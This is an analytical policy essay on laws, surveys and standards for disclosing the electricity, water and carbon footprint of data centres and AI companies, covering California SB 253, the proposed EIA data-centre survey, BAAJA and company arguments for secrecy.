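SB 253 is the only rule in the table that makes companies publish part of their carbon footprint. They must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, according to Linklaters' *California SB 253 CARB defers first year reporting deadline to November 10*. WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026) reports that California moved the first deadline from 10 August to 10 November, and that its detailed regulation took effect on 12 October, less than a month before the reports were due.

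Fenwick's *10 Things Companies Need to Know About California’s SB 253* (2026) describes a first-year exception for companies that, in December 2024, were neither collecting emissions data nor planning to. This exception might explain why searches found no filing from OpenAI or Anthropic, though neither company is known to have used it.

On 9 November, the day before the deadline, a federal appeals court gave a split ruling on a free-speech challenge by business groups. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. States have more freedom to require such speech. The court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting of these two scopes reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 per cent.

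The judges treated Scope 3 differently because it concerns other companies' conduct. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges thought figures from suppliers or industry averages would not be accurate enough to justify the requirement, and that voluntary reporting or state estimates would be less burdensome.

That reasoning applies less well to rented computing than to office supplies. Cloud providers have meter readings and rental records, so the electricity used by rented machines is easier to calculate than most of Scope 3. The court was judging Scope 3 as a whole, but rented computing is probably the largest part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's footprints.

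The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, Morrison Foerster expects the court to block the whole law, including the reports companies have just filed. Either side could seek a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

### What Washington plans to collect

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed a yearly survey of data centres, Form EIA-872. It would cover about 1,400 respondents, and EIA expects each to spend a little under nine hours on the form, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). At the hourly rate EIA uses, that comes to about $830 per response, so cost is a weak reason for a cloud company to object.

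The survey covers buildings and separate areas within them, along with their cooling and backup power. It also covers campuses that share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a federal law that protects confidential statistics, so a town couldn't use them to learn about the data centre next door. National totals would still help researchers, whose estimates of AI's electricity use in 2025 range from 80 to 200 TWh. They would get a measured total for American data centres, but would still have to estimate AI's share.

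It is not yet certain that companies will have to respond. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that EIA was planning a mandatory survey. EIA told the senators by letter that its voluntary pilots were a way to find questions that would work in a mandatory survey. But the November notice doesn't specify whether the survey is mandatory, according to Voltgrid News. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and EIA intends to run the survey later that year.

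The pilots show what the form might cover. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area, and planned to ask about energy sources, electricity use and servers. Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* also lists floor area and power generated on site.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) may provide another source of the data, because it would make utilities report their electricity sales to data centres separately (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The bill is mainly meant to speed up permits for energy projects, and *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes it as a major boost to the AI boom. The House passed the final version by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, sending it to President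 Trump (Boudreaux, 2026, *Federal bill boosting energy grid, data center buildout heads to Trump's desk*).

Utilities would report these sales on the existing Form 861, according to 商傳媒. This could reveal more than the dedicated survey, because EIA already publishes much of the Form 861 data for each utility. If a rural utility served only one large data centre, the new figure would be close to that site's electricity use. EIA might withhold such figures for that reason. Sales data would also exclude electricity that a company generates itself, such as the output of SpaceXAI's gas turbines near Memphis.

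Grid regulators are collecting information too. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to put customers that use 50 megawatts or more on a register of large loads. The register is meant to keep the grid reliable, not to inform the public.

### The reasons companies give

Boris Gamazaychikov, co-founder of the advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that "there is a bit of a reluctance to share a lot of things." He attributed this to competition and to the companies being publicly traded. Rivals could use a company's electricity figures to estimate how much computing it has and how fast it is adding more.

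But Google, Microsoft and Meta compete in the same markets as Amazon and publish their totals. Microsoft also lists electricity use for 29 locations. It published those figures about a year after the period they cover, too late to be of much use to a rival planning its next purchases. Amazon could use the same delay. EIA already requires industrial companies, which also have competitors, to answer energy surveys.

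The competition argument is stronger for figures about a single model. If a developer published how much energy each model uses per request, a rival could estimate how much computing each answer takes and the developer's profit on it. That might justify keeping some figures confidential, but a yearly total for the whole company would reveal far less.

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. A diagram of a site's backup power, or a live reading of its electricity use, could help someone plan an attack. The site's total electricity use for the previous year is much less useful for that. Large data centres are visible in satellite photographs, Epoch AI publishes estimates of their capacity, and Meta lists the electricity use of each data centre it owns, identifying each one by name.

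Customer confidentiality matters most when a cloud provider runs an entire site for one customer, such as an AI developer, because publishing the site's electricity use also reveals the customer's. Microsoft largely avoids this problem by publishing one figure for each location, which can combine several sites and many customers. The customer could also agree to publication. User privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their own totals, because a company-wide figure reveals nothing about any one user.

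The lack of a common standard is a fair explanation for why companies' figures differ, but it doesn't justify withholding them, as Meta's two figures for indirect water use show. It hardly applies to electricity. Companies may count different operations, but a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere, so Amazon could report its total electricity use without a new standard.

Google objects that averages mislead about local effects. The best response is to publish local figures, which Google does for water but not for electricity, so outsiders can't calculate local ratios of water use to electricity use. Microsoft publishes both figures for the locations it lists.

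### A city that sued to keep Google's water use secret

Local authorities often know how much water and power a data centre will use, because they supply the water or approve the plans. Developers commonly ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before sharing these details. Companies have a reasonable case for secrecy while they are still choosing a site, since landowners may raise their prices if they know the buyer is Google. That reason no longer applies once the company has bought the land, and residents need the figures before their council votes.

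A local authority may go to court to keep a company's water use secret. In 2021 The Oregonian, a newspaper, asked The Dalles, a small city in Oregon where Google has data centres, for Google's water use. The city refused, arguing that the figures were a trade secret, and sued the newspaper when the local district attorney ordered it to release them. The city settled the case in December 2022 and released the records. Google's data centres had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city.

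Residents had a strong interest in that number, particularly as Google was planning more data centres there. Google now publishes water use for individual sites, so it is hard to believe the figure was ever an important trade secret. Few residents' groups have the money and lawyers to fight for more than a year, as the newspaper did.

### What a common standard would settle

The ISO/IEC 30134 standards already define the simpler measures for data centres, such as PUE and WUE. The EU's labels should make these ratios more comparable in Europe by specifying details such as where operators measure computing energy and which water they count.

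Work on standards for AI itself is less advanced. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, more than 30 public and private partners presented a roadmap for standards on AI's environmental impact. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), the roadmap sets out guidelines for assessing AI and identifies where ISO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the engineers' association IEEE could cooperate on standards. As a roadmap, it does not itself give companies a method for calculating their impact.

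An ITU-convened working group took on the job of measuring different AI workloads and finding gaps in current methods. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt and OpenAI's 0.34 Wh aren't comparable now because companies calculate per-prompt figures in different ways. A good standard would make them comparable by specifying the length of the prompt and answer, whether idle machines count, and whether companies report a mean or a median.

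One existing standard, ISO/IEC 21031, shows how this could work for carbon. It defines a score for software:

carbon score = (energy × carbon intensity of the local grid + share of hardware manufacture) ÷ functional unit

The functional unit could be one prompt. Clean-power certificates don't reduce the score, so a Gemini prompt would get the higher, location-based figure. However, companies can choose their own functional unit, so two scores may not be comparable. The standard also doesn't cover water or land.

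The EU AI Act also allows the Commission to specify how developers calculate a model's energy use. That could let regulators compare the figures, but the public would still not see them.

The same summit launched a coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners. Its founding members include Mistral AI, Nvidia and IBM, but not Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. The absent companies may still contribute through the standards bodies, but standards on AI's footprint will achieve little if the biggest firms don't adopt them.

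### Who should make companies publish?

Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios, "We'd love to see one holistic interoperable standard." She has a point, because companies that operate worldwide would otherwise have to calculate the same quantity differently for Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. But agreeing on a standard takes years, and the company that publishes the least shouldn't use the wait as an excuse. Amazon could publish its total electricity use now and adopt a standard for indirect water use once one exists.

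Gamazaychikov expects pressure from the tech companies' customers, such as consumer brands, to achieve more than governments will. His firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact, so he has a commercial interest in companies caring about it. Large customers can make data a condition of a contract, but a cloud provider can satisfy them by sharing figures privately, as the big providers already do with emissions estimates for each customer's account. The halt to California's Scope 3 rule also gives customers less reason to ask for data.

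He said in July that he didn't expect "anything regulatory" to happen soon. Since then the Commission has adopted its labels, EIA has proposed its survey and Congress has passed the BAAJA. None of these measures will make a company publish its AI footprint, so he has been right about AI so far, though he was too pessimistic about data centres.

In a United Nations University press release, Kaveh Madani, who led the university's research, called the Initiative "an opportunity to be proactive instead of reactive." He argued that openness would help the industry correct misconceptions about AI, which he blamed partly on disinformation campaigns. This is a sensible appeal to self-interest, but it would work best for companies whose figures are better than people fear, since those with worse figures have good reason to withhold them. Madani isn't relying on voluntary disclosure alone, as he also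 co-wrote the report that recommends making disclosure mandatory.

Supporters of mandatory rules want the data for different reasons. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley want to check whether companies keep their promises to pay their share of utility costs. *Information is Power* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, argues that grid operators without reliable figures have to plan too cautiously, which raises everyone's bills. The investor advocacy group Ceres reaffirmed its support for California's disclosure laws after the November ruling.

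The case for a legal duty to disclose is strongest for each site's electricity and water use. Operators already measure or estimate both, the figures describe their own operations, and Microsoft and Meta have shown that a company can publish many of them without obvious harm. A law would also remove the disadvantage of going first, because every competitor would have to publish at the same time. The case for requiring full lifecycle figures now is weaker, while analysts still disagree about how to count reservoirs, mines and wind farms.

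ARI wants Congress to make EIA collect more detailed figures, with training separated from inference. A survey of data-centre operators alone probably couldn't separate the two, because cloud providers may not know what their customers run on rented chips. The law would have to require AI developers to report as well.
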